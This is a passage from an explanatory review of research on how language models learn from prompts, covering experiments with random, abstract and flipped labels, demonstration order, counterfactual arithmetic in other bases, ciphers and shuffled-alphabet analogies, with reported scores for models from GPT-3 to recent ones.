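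One family of tasks used rare pairs of letters, such as "qx". If models only echoed their prompts, these pairs should have appeared in the output whenever they were in the prompt. When the prompt listed the pairs but asked GPT-4o for an ordinary English story, they accounted for about 0.2% of the letter pairs in its typical output. When the prompt described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language, they accounted for 57%. In another family, models added an irrelevant verb after each main verb. When the instructions also said that the two verbs should be unrelated in meaning, their typical similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.20, on a scale where 1 means the same.

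The translation tasks are the strictest because they have answer keys. In the first, the model had to translate a sentence meaning "Mary spoke to her mother. Her mother smiled" from language A into language B. The verb moves from the end of the sentence to the middle. The tense endings swap, so "-qw" marks the past in A but the future in B. Language B expresses family relationships as metaphors about time, so Mary's mother is "she-before-Mary", or "pxmqiMary". The correct answer is "Mary gjyqazkjx pxmqiMary. PxmqiMary qtojx."

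The second task replaces words with digits and punctuation marks. The sentences are "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad", and the answer is:

354075608095!-3408607095#-

In the first half, 3 is a pronoun, 5 makes it female and 4 makes it possessive, so 354 is "her". The 0 is a space. Next, 7 is a male parent, 5 makes it female and 6 makes it possessive, so 756 is "mother's". "Cat" is 8, and 95! is "was happy", with 5 now marking the past tense. None of these symbols has its usual meaning, and the prompt spells the digits out as words, so a model can't copy the answer from the prompt.

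Zimmerman and colleagues compared short runs of characters in each output with those in the answer key. A score of 1 means they match, and 0 means they share none. The scores given here are medians.

| Model | Letters | Digits and punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, thinking on | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3, thinking off | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Llama 3 (base model) | 0.39 | 0 |

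With thinking enabled, Qwen sometimes matched the answer keys exactly. A model that used only surface regularities would have almost no chance of producing the correct digit string, because nearly every familiar pattern would lead to a different answer. The strong thesis covers everything these models do, so a few clear exceptions refute it.

The models also still depend on familiar forms. All five scored worse when the symbols became stranger, and four went from partial success to little or none. On the letter task, the prompt illustrated the family rule with "vfmqimqiJohn", meaning John's grandfather. In many of its answers, GPT-4o copied this example and changed only the name, writing "vfmqimqiMary", or Mary's grandfather, when the correct answer was Mary's mother.

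For base models, the evidence is much weaker than Zimmerman and colleagues suggest. Every model beat random strings on the letter task, but the prompt contains most of the answer, so copying from it would earn a fair score. Llama sometimes repeated the original sentence. On the digit task, it did no better than random strings of the same symbols. In the story test, its use of rare letter pairs did not reliably differ between when it had to write in the new language and when it had only seen them. Llama's best result was with the double verbs, where similarity fell from 0.87 to 0.34, but it produced only 68 and 131 usable pairs in the two versions, while the other models produced between about 600 and 1,300. The experiment refutes the strong thesis for models with further training, but only makes it less certain for models that only predict text, as GPT-3 did.

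With the same weights, Qwen's score on the digit task rose from 0.05 to 0.65 when thinking mode let it write out intermediate steps. The main difficulty seems to have been applying about 17 rules at once, rather than understanding each one.

The weak thesis survives, since a system could turn "cat" into 8 without connecting either symbol to an animal. Zimmerman and colleagues say they are not claiming that models reason or understand as people do. The 2021 paper's warnings about bias and cost are also unaffected. Julia Witte Zimmerman, the first author, says she agrees with a September 2026 article in which Gebru and Bender criticise the hype around AI. In her summary, some of the framing of recent progress is meant to serve political and financial interests at the expense of other people and the environment.

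### Has general intelligence arrived?

In their 2026 article on human-level intelligence, Chen and colleagues made one of the strongest cases that current models already have general intelligence. They argue that general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either. Marcus and his two colleagues disagree, citing their objection about transfer to new situations. Thore Graepel went further in an October 2026 MIT Technology Review article, "Don't be fooled—LLMs don't reason".

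Part of this disagreement is about what counts as general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and many colleagues published in 2025, requires an AI to match a well-educated adult across ten areas of ability, including reasoning, memory and vision. GPT-4 scored 27% on this scale and GPT-5 a little under 60%. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. More test results would not settle the disagreement, because both sides can agree that a model with frozen weights doesn't learn from its conversations and still disagree about whether such a model is generally intelligent.

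The psychologist Steven Pinker would drop the term. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters…*, an essay from the GPT-3 period, he called human intelligence "a dubious benchmark for artificial systems" and asked why engineers shouldn't just build the best possible translator or self-driving car. He wrote that only someone who thinks of intelligence as an all-powerful elixir would care whether the best automated driver was also a good babysitter. His objection is a good reason not to treat generality as a single quantity, but it doesn't explain how one model can translate, program and prove theorems with the same weights.

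Marcus and his colleagues' objection about transfer is different because it concerns a fact. If models fail when a task differs from their training data, Chen and colleagues' evidence shows less than they think, even by their own definition; otherwise, the sceptics need another objection. Graepel's title combines both kinds of dispute, since whether a model reasons depends on what counts as reasoning and on how the model handles a problem it hasn't seen before.

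## Experiments that alter the examples in the prompt

A few-shot score alone can't show whether a model learned a task from the prompt or recognised one it had learned in training. Researchers have tried to distinguish the two by changing the demonstrations while keeping the task and test questions the same. If the model scores as well after they remove some information from the demonstrations, its accuracy did not depend on that information. The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2021 to 2023 and used GPT-3 and other models of that period, but several groups have since run similar tests on newer models.

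### Translation with no examples

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, took the demonstrations out altogether. They had two smaller GPT-3 models, which OpenAI sold as Babbage and Curie, translate from French to English. They tried the prompt style of the GPT-3 paper, a bare layout with the labels "French:" and "English:", and a prompt that introduced a masterful translator. These are the BLEU scores:

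| Prompt | Demonstrations | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper's style | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| GPT-3 paper's style | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| GPT-3 paper's style | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| "French: … English:" | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| "French: … English:" | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| "French: … English:" | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

With the bare layout, ten demonstrations barely improved performance, and a single one made both models worse. The models sometimes continued the single example as if it were the start of a story, which may explain the drop. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that demonstrations often serve as "task location", meaning they direct a model to a task it can already do.

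They also compared their results with OpenAI's published scores of 36.4 and 38.3 for 64 demonstrations, which none of their own prompts reached. That comparison is doubtful because they assumed the two models had 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, while Pan and colleagues later put them at 1.3 and 6.7 billion. The comparisons within the table don't depend on the models' size.

The experiment shows that the models could do better than they did with the GPT-3 paper's zero-shot prompts, so part of the apparent benefit of demonstrations came from clearing up a confusing prompt. But translation was the easiest case for this argument because, as Brown and colleagues had said, the ability to translate must come from pretraining. The result is weak evidence about tasks that a model can't already do.

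### Four versions of one prompt

Later experiments kept the demonstrations but changed their labels. Suppose a prompt contains four short film reviews, each with a label, and ends with a fifth, "Amazing", for the model to label. The table shows four versions of this prompt. Its last two columns give the expected answer from a model that relies only on what it learned in pretraining and from one that follows the rule in the demonstrations.

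| Version | "Subpar acting" | "Beautiful film" | "Dull plot" | "Lovely songs" | Relies on pretraining | Follows the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | negative | positive | negative | positive | positive | positive |
| Random | negative | negative | positive | positive | positive | no rule to follow |
| Abstract | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | a guess | 0 |
| Flipped | positive | negative | positive | negative | positive | negative |

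With correct labels, both kinds of model give the same answer, so ordinary few-shot scores can't distinguish them. Random labels remove the rule linking reviews to labels, but the words "positive" and "negative" still show that the task is to judge sentiment, so this version tests task recognition. Abstract labels don't indicate the task, and a model can find the right answer only from how the reviews are paired with numbers, so this version tests task learning. Flipped labels make the rule in the prompt contradict the ordinary meaning of the words.

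### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in the demonstrations with random ones. They tested six language models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3's 175 billion. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, but only six for GPT-3 and one other large model. Each prompt normally contained 16 demonstrations. Random labels lowered scores by no more than 5 points for nearly all models, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Demonstrations with random labels still worked much better than no demonstrations.

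Min and colleagues also changed other parts of the demonstrations to find out what they contributed. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from an unrelated source lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most of their set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. When the demonstrations listed only texts or only labels, the models did about as well as with no demonstrations, or worse. The demonstrations therefore helped much more by showing the kind of text, the possible answers and the format than by showing which answer went with which text.

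Min and colleagues concluded that whether models learn new tasks from a prompt depends on how learning is defined. Their results suggest that models do not pick up the link between inputs and labels from the prompt, but do adapt to the format and the range of answers, which counts as learning under a broader definition. They added that in-context learning might not work for a task whose rule the model had not learned in pretraining.

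The experiment cannot support this last suggestion. Random labels contain no rule to learn, so even a model that was excellent at learning from demonstrations would do best to rely on its pretraining. The experiment shows that models can do without correct labels on familiar tasks, but it does not show that they are unable to use them. The averages also hide exceptions. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial news, and nearly 10 points across classification tasks when every label was wrong.

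### Abstract labels

Pan and colleagues compared the correct, random and abstract versions on 16 classification datasets. They tested GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, Meta's LLaMA models up to 65 billion, and Meta's OPT models up to 66 billion. For the abstract version, they also removed any wording that described the task. Models tend to associate even a number such as "0" with negative, so the researchers reassigned the symbols at random for every test question.

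With random labels, even the smallest models scored above chance. The 350-million-parameter GPT-3 scored about 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations, and the OPT model of the same size about 5. But neither larger models nor more demonstrations improved accuracy much.

With abstract labels, by contrast, small models had low accuracy and gained almost nothing from extra demonstrations, while large models did better and kept improving as the number of demonstrations grew to 32. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate with abstract labels as with correct ones. The largest LLaMA model fell short of its accuracy with correct labels, but it also improved with more demonstrations.

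This largely explains Min and colleagues' result. Most of their models had 13 billion parameters or fewer, and models of that size get most of their few-shot accuracy from recognising the task. Random labels reduce accuracy more in larger models, because those models use the labels. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, applied the same tests to copies of models saved at intervals during pretraining. From one copy to the next, recognition often improved while learning got worse, or the reverse, and for some models this happened more than half the time. The trade-off was generally milder in larger models. Some of it may be noise, because Wang and colleagues counted any pair of opposite changes larger than one percentage point.

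Pan and colleagues' result is evidence that large models can learn something from a prompt that they could not have learned beforehand, because the choice of whether 0 meant positive was arbitrary. But they learn only a small amount this way. The model can already distinguish praise from criticism, so once it has identified that as the relevant distinction, it needs only one more bit of information to match the numbers to the two sides. Scores with abstract labels also rose more steeply for sentiment than for judging whether one sentence follows from another, which was harder for these models to begin with. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that models might be mapping the demonstrations back to concepts from pretraining, which would be an advanced form of task recognition.

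### Flipped labels

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) tested flipped labels and unrelated ones such as "foo" and "bar". They used 16 demonstrations per label and 100 test questions per dataset. They marked answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped rule would score well below 50%.

OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a successor to GPT-3 that had been instruction-tuned (fine-tuned to follow instructions), scored 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% when all of them were flipped. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed every answer it gave with correct labels. The original GPT-3 never fell clearly below 50%, even at its full size. Flipped labels could bring its accuracy down to about 50% but could not make it consistently give the opposite answers, so Jerry Wei and colleagues classed it with the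 small models.

OpenAI did not disclose the size of text-davinci-002, and it was trained differently from GPT-3, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of scale. Google's PaLM models are better evidence because they differ only in size. The smaller ones mostly followed the labels' ordinary meaning, while a larger one's accuracy fell as low as 31% when every label was flipped.

The instruction-tuned versions of PaLM were better than the originals at learning the arbitrary labels "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points for the smallest model. Yet even with every label in the prompt flipped, their accuracy never fell clearly below 50%. A model can therefore be good at learning arbitrary labels and still not follow examples that label favorable film reviews negative. Resistance to flipped labels isn't good evidence that a model can't learn from its prompt, since in ordinary use a label that contradicts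 its text is usually a mistake.

Jerry Wei and colleagues also replaced the texts with lists of numbers, used a linear rule to divide the lists into two groups, and gave the groups unrelated labels. Large enough models did better than chance. This is stronger evidence of task learning than the sentiment tests, because lists of numbers have no familiar division into positive and negative. The model has to learn both the rule and the labels from the demonstrations.

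Recent studies broadly support these findings but disagree about how large a model has to be to learn flipped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models cannot do so because the label words' usual meanings constrain their predictions. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model adopted flipped labels for financial news but needed many more demonstrations than it did to adopt a persona. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), however, every model, including two with about 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, learned the flipped labels on text-understanding tasks. Whether a model learns flipped labels seems to depend on the task and the number of demonstrations as well as on the model's size.

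Two studies from 2026 show that the labels' role still varies with the task. *Seeing the Unseen* used a Mistral model to detect illicit advertising. It found that 32 demonstrations without labels gave worse results than no demonstrations, and that the original label words worked better than abstract ones. *When Demonstrations Fail* shuffled the labels on sound clips given to two audio models. On tasks with two or four possible labels, the models hardly used the link between clip and label, which is close to what Min and colleagues found for text.

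Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested models on political texts, with a written definition for every label. In one experiment, they gave every definition a different label, so that the prompt might define a rally under the name "march". When the demonstrations still used the old labels, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model scored about 0.02 out of 1 on the new scheme. When the researchers relabelled the demonstrations to match the new definitions, it scored between 0.49 and 0.70. A fairly small model could follow the changed definitions, provided the demonstrations matched them.

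Mishra and colleagues searched thousands of labelled texts for demonstrations that resembled each test question. They then tested a method that used no language model and predicted the most common label among those demonstrations. On the two datasets where demonstrations had helped the model most, this method achieved 74% to 93% of the model's improvement. A model may therefore need very little ability to get high few-shot scores when researchers choose demonstrations for their similarity to the question. This objection does not apply to GPT-3's original scores, because Brown and colleagues drew most of their demonstrations at random.

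### Order, wording and hidden labels

Features of the demonstrations that are unrelated to the task, such as their order, can also affect the score. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model four labelled film reviews and changed only their order. Accuracy ranged from 54.3%, barely above guessing, to 93.4%.

Zhao and colleagues traced this to three biases. GPT-3 favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt, labels that appeared near its end, and words common in general. After three positive reviews followed by one negative review, it called nearly 90% of the test reviews negative. When sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common categories, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The first bias explains why one demonstration can be worse than none, since the model often repeats the only label in the prompt.

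They measured the bias of each prompt by replacing the test review with "N/A". A fair prompt would give 50% for each label, but one of theirs gave 61.8% for positive. The correction is to divide the probability of each label y by its probability after "N/A":

score(y) = P(y | prompt, review) / P(y | prompt, "N/A")

Suppose the model gives a review a 60% chance of being positive. The corrected scores are 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the answer changes to negative. This correction, which is similar to the one Brown and colleagues applied to three datasets, raised average accuracy by up to 30 points. For one prompt, moving the cut-off for "positive" from 50% to 68% would have made the model 94% accurate. The model had been separating good reviews from bad ones quite well, but the bias pushed many of the bad ones above the 50% cut-off.

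In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 orders of four demonstrations and found no order that was good in general. The accuracy rankings of these orders were almost unrelated between the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models, with a correlation of 0.05. Larger models were less sensitive to order on easy tasks. On film reviews, the standard deviation across prompts was 10.7 points for the smaller model and 0.6 for the larger. But in separating opinions from factual statements, the larger model averaged 71.2% and still had a standard deviation of 7.3 points.

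Brown and colleagues drew new demonstrations for each test question, which probably limited the effect of this instability on the GPT-3 paper's results. An unlucky order would spoil the answer to one question rather than the whole test. But a bias towards common words does not average out across questions, and it would have made GPT-3 look less capable than it was.

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) pointed out in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that researchers often choose a prompt by testing several on a large set of labelled questions. They may use hundreds of examples to select a prompt that contains only five. Perez and colleagues called this practice "tuned" few-shot learning and named Brown and colleagues among those who had done it.

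"True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models" (Perez et al., 2021) tested nine models on facts such as where Dante was born, with up to 16 wordings for each type of fact. It then chose a wording using only the five examples in the prompt. One method hid each example in turn and checked how well the model predicted it from the other four. The wordings chosen this way scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones, and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best. For the full-size GPT-3, the method found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice.

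GPT-3-style scores probably overstate what a person with only a handful of labelled examples could have achieved. This overstatement matters less when asking what the model can do, because searching for a good prompt wording doesn't change the model's weights.

Newer models vary less, at least on average. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models of up to 27 billion parameters, along with GPT-5-nano, on ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each. Changing the order produced a standard deviation of about 2 points, nearly as much as changing the demonstrations. GPT-5-nano was slightly more sensitive to order than to the choice of examples. The study did not include the full-size GPT-5, and its datasets differ from the earlier ones, so the earlier figure of 10 points and this one of 2 are only roughly comparable.

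Even correctly labelled demonstrations can lower a model's accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of 32 film reviews with small edits, such as changing "I can say" to "I can't say", and corrected the labels to match. When all 32 demonstrations were edited this way, the accuracy of Llama-2-7B on ordinary reviews fell from 96.4% to 56.9%, and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 98.2% to 66.0%. Replacing the reviews with irrelevant facts reduced accuracy much less, so the models seem to have picked up a misleading pattern from the edited reviews rather than simply lost track of the task. The largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected.

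### Do current models still need demonstrations?

On many standard tests, demonstrations now make little difference to strong models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that recent models usually did as well or better on reasoning problems without worked solutions in the prompt. The examples mainly helped the models put their answers in the expected format. *From Harm to Help* (2025) found that worked solutions lowered the accuracy of every reasoning model it tested on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Adding more solutions lowered accuracy further. The researchers had picked the solutions for their relevance to each problem, so poor examples are an unlikely explanation.

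Qiu and colleagues' results on logic puzzles are more mixed. These are the percentages of hard puzzles that several models solved with no demonstrations and with eight ordinary ones:

| Model | No demonstrations | Eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.3 | 75.2 |
| Gemma-4-4B | 61.5 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0 | 87.1 |
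| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3 | 85.9 |

The two older models at the top gained about 16 points each. Of the four newer models, two gained and two lost a little. The larger newer models also score much higher without demonstrations, so demonstrations have less room to improve their scores.

All of these models were trained further after pretraining. Base models are closer to GPT-3, and demonstrations still affect their performance a great deal. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a new base model, the quality and length of the demonstrations can both change reasoning scores substantially, and longer worked solutions generally help on a standard mathematics test. For harder problems, the developers left out the demonstrations because examples can limit how long a model reasons. Some base models could then solve difficult problems, though only in a few of many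 attempts, while others did much worse. The limit on reasoning length may also partly explain why worked solutions hurt reasoning models, which have learned to reason at length without them.

If a model does equally well with and without demonstrations, its training may have covered more tasks than GPT-3's, including the one being tested. This is very plausible for competition mathematics. The model may also understand instructions better, and learn from one sentence what GPT-3 could work out only from a list of examples. Broader training would show only that the model can do many tasks, whereas carrying out an unfamiliar instruction would be evidence of a more general ability to do new ones, even though the model learned the rule from a description instead of examples. Ordinary benchmarks can't separate the two explanations, because their tasks are familiar and their instructions are clear.

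Changing the instruction is one way to separate them. Mishra and colleagues gave their models the rearranged definitions without demonstrations. On news reports of protests, Llama-3.3-70B followed the new definitions 24.5% of the time and the labels' original meanings 57% of the time. On sentences from party manifestos, the figures were 0% and 49.5%. Its usual success on such tasks therefore comes more from repertoire than from reading the definitions. This was a harsh test, since the label names kept their ordinary meanings, which conflicted with the instruction, as flipped labels do. The invented languages described earlier had no such conflict built into every answer, and Qwen3 came close to the right translations when it could write out its reasoning.

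Demonstrations still help the newest models when the rest of the prompt leaves the task unclear. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested three recent commercial models on networks of fruit names. The models had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one, but the instruction told them only to complete the pattern with one of the allowed words. Accuracy rose substantially with the number of demonstrations, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% with 32 of them. When the researchers shuffled the route through the network, the models did clearly worse, so they were not just ruling out wrong answers. The researchers had turned reasoning off or down to its lowest setting, and a model that could reason more might need far fewer demonstrations.

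## Experiments that move the task away from the training data

Changing the labels in a sentiment prompt leaves the underlying task familiar, because any language model has read a great deal of praise and criticism. In the 2020 post that called the GPT-3 paper disappointing, nostalgebraist suggested a harder test. If GPT-3 calculated its sums instead of recalling them, nostalgebraist reasoned, it might have built a model of ordinary arithmetic from the many related numbers in its training text, or it might have a general ability to follow abstract rules. In the second case, it should also be able to do "fake arithmetics", in which + and − mean something else and the prompt makes the new meanings clear.

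nostalgebraist thought the second possibility unlikely and called it "wild". Yet only in that case would the demonstrations have much to add, because they would pick out one set of rules from a huge number of possible ones.

A general reasoner should do about as well on an invented arithmetic as on a real one of equal difficulty. Its error rate should depend on how complicated the rule is, not how common it is. Most experiments since have found that models do worse on the unfamiliar version of a task, but still much better than guessing. The drop means that their ordinary scores depended partly on their training text, and the remaining accuracy means that they are doing more than recall.

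### Common numbers and an unknown symbol

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's training text, so outsiders could not count how often a particular number appeared in it. The research group EleutherAI did release the training text for its own GPT-style models. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted the whole numbers in that text and compared the counts with the accuracy of three models, the largest of which was GPT-J.

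With two demonstrations, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplications right. Razeghi and colleagues ranked the problems by how often the first number appeared in the training text, and found that accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on the top tenth than on the bottom tenth. For addition, average accuracy was 88.2% and the gap was 16.8 points. Even the rare numbers appeared millions of times in the training text.

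However, common numbers also tend to be small or round, and 2 or 10 is easier for anyone to multiply by than 67, so some of the 77.6 points must come from this. A comparison of neighbouring numbers is more convincing. GPT-J's accuracy differed by more than 20 points between multiplying by 24 and multiplying by 23, which is less common.

Razeghi and colleagues also ran a test that comes close to fake arithmetic. They replaced "plus" or "times" with the symbol "#", so that the model had to work out the operation from the demonstrations. These are GPT-J's scores in per cent:

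| Demonstrations | "plus" | "#" meaning plus | "times" | "#" meaning times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.2 | 7.8 | 35.9 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 91.4 | 9.8 | 39.2 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 89.6 | 19.8 | 42.9 | 9.4 |
| 16 | 88.6 | 26.2 | 40.9 | 11.0 |

Extra demonstrations made almost no difference with "plus", which fits nostalgebraist's argument that they shouldn't. With "#", accuracy more than tripled, so GPT-J was getting something from the examples, but very little. A person knows what "#" means after two examples like 23 # 18 = 41, while GPT-J with 16 examples got fewer than a third as many sums right as it did with "plus". It also improved mostly on common numbers, and the accuracy gap between the most and least common tenths grew from 18.1 to 38.5 points.

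Razeghi and colleagues concluded that GPT-J could not infer the operation and might be matching patterns from its training data. This conclusion goes a little too far, because guessing would not get 26% of such sums exactly right. GPT-J is also about one-thirtieth the size of GPT-3, and small models did badly with abstract labels too.

### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of test on much stronger models, including GPT-4. They describe a task as a function f_w, where w stands for the conditions under which it takes place. Their counterfactual tasks keep the general procedure f and change w, for example from base 10 to base 9.

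Base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8, and each place is worth nine times the place to its right. In 27 + 62, the right column is 7 + 2, which makes nine, written as 0 with 1 carried. The left column is 2 + 6 + 1, which also makes nine, so the answer is 100. In base 10, the same sum is 25 + 56 = 81. A model that reverts to base 10 will answer 89.

A model might also fail because it has misunderstood the instruction, so Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check to each task. For base 9, they asked what number follows a given one. The table shows some of GPT-4's results, in per cent, when it was instructed to think step by step and given no demonstrations.

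| Task | Changed rule | Usual version | Changed version | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Placing objects on a map | Compass turned by 180 degrees | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
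| Completing a set in the card game SET | One attribute must be mixed | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

GPT-4 did worse on every changed version, but the size of the drop varied widely. In chess, it scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it showed almost no ability to apply the rules to the new layout, even though it always correctly identified where the pieces started. In base 9, it scored far above chance.

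The number bases best test whether errors follow complexity or unfamiliarity, because column addition works the same way in all of them. Bases 9 and 11 are closest to base 10, but programmers use 8 and 16. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, compared with 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11. Similarly, in the map task, GPT-4 still placed 71% of the maps correctly when only north and south were swapped, perhaps because some plotting software measures height downwards. These results are consistent with GPT-4 having had more practice with some rules than with others.

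The usual and changed versions also appear to draw on some of the same skill. GPT-4 did worse on longer sums in both bases, and guitar chords that were easier for it with normal tuning were also easier with altered tuning. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model. For addition, recall seems to have contributed a good deal. As the sums grew from two to four digits, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 but from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9.

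Demonstrations narrowed the gap. Each one showed a sum worked out step by step:

| Demonstrations | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

One worked sum raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 8 from 60.2% to 97.3%. A single example is hardly enough to teach base 8, so this looks like task recognition, in which GPT-4 apparently already had the method and needed to see which one to use. The slower improvement in base 9 looks more like learning, although better use of a half-familiar method would produce the same curve. In bases 11 and 16, which need letters as extra digits, one demonstration lowered accuracy. Wu and colleagues thought demonstrations alone were unlikely to close the gap completely, since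 the improvement was levelling off by the sixteenth demonstration.

Wu and colleagues did not test people on these tasks. They hypothesize that people might also do worse under time pressure but could adapt with enough time to think and revise. They point out that musicians often transpose a tune by recalling it in the usual key and then shifting each note, which makes the unfamiliar key harder for them too. The hypothesis is plausible, so a gap alone doesn't show that a reasoner lacks general ability. Whether the gap shrinks with more time or practice matters more, and sixteen examples cut GPT-4's gap in base 9 from about 60 points to 12.

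The changed rules were also not completely new. Base 9 appears on the web, MATLAB counts from 1, and a real chess variant uses rearranged pieces, so some of GPT-4's success on the changed versions could also come from training. Later researchers avoided much of this problem by inventing languages and describing them in prompts without examples. Models again scored lower as the symbols became less familiar, but they did not always fail.

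### When the right answer looks wrong

A task can become unfamiliar even if its rule stays the same, because the correct answer may be something people rarely write. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that, because of how language models are trained, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would be more accurate when the task, the answer or the input was more probable as text, even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant.

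They tested this on eleven tasks, including simple ciphers that shift every letter by a fixed number of places. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence shifted by 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was shifted by 12, it answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent English and begins in nearly the same way, as if GPT-4 had deciphered a little of the text and then made up a likely sentence.

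Some of GPT-4's other scores show the same effect:

| Task | More probable version | Less probable version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher; the answer is a likely or unlikely sentence | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words; the answer is a likely or unlikely sentence | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin; the variant is common or rare | 42% | 23% |
| Encode a sentence with a shift of 13; the input is likely or unlikely | 21% | 11% |

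GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

Bayes' rule helps to explain why a likely answer has an advantage:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

A perfect decoder would find only one answer that fits the input, so the last factor could not change the result. A decoder that makes mistakes has several candidates left, and the last factor favours the most ordinary one. People read smudged handwriting in a similar way, choosing whatever word makes sense in the sentence, which usually works but causes errors when the correct text is strange. The effect therefore shows that GPT-4 applied the rule unreliably and filled in the rest from its knowledge of text. Its score of 13% on unlikely sentences is still far higher than guessing could achieve.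 McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected mistakes, so these scores do not indicate how often GPT-4 fails in ordinary use.

A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), repeated the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On many of the tasks, o1 did much better than earlier models, but it still made more errors on less probable text.

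### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

Melanie Mitchell tried letter-string puzzles on GPT-3 in 2020, and the puzzles later became the subject of a longer dispute that included comparisons with human participants. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022; journal version 2023), the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that large language models could solve many kinds of text-based analogy without demonstrations. They used four kinds of problem, including letter strings, and took the results as evidence of an emergent ability to reason by analogy.

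Critics suspected that the models relied on having seen these puzzles, or at least the alphabet, many times in training. *Response: Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2023) proposed two changes, an invented alphabet and steps of two letters instead of one. A model with a general ability should do about as well after either change. People took the same tests, mainly to check that the new problems were valid.

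Martha Lewis and Mitchell used shuffled alphabets. Suppose e and m trade places, so the alphabet begins a, b, c, d, m, f, g. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c m", then "i j k l" should become "i j k e", because e now follows l. Someone following the ordinary alphabet would answer "i j k m". According to *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026), the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply on such problems, but people did about equally well with ordinary and shuffled alphabets.

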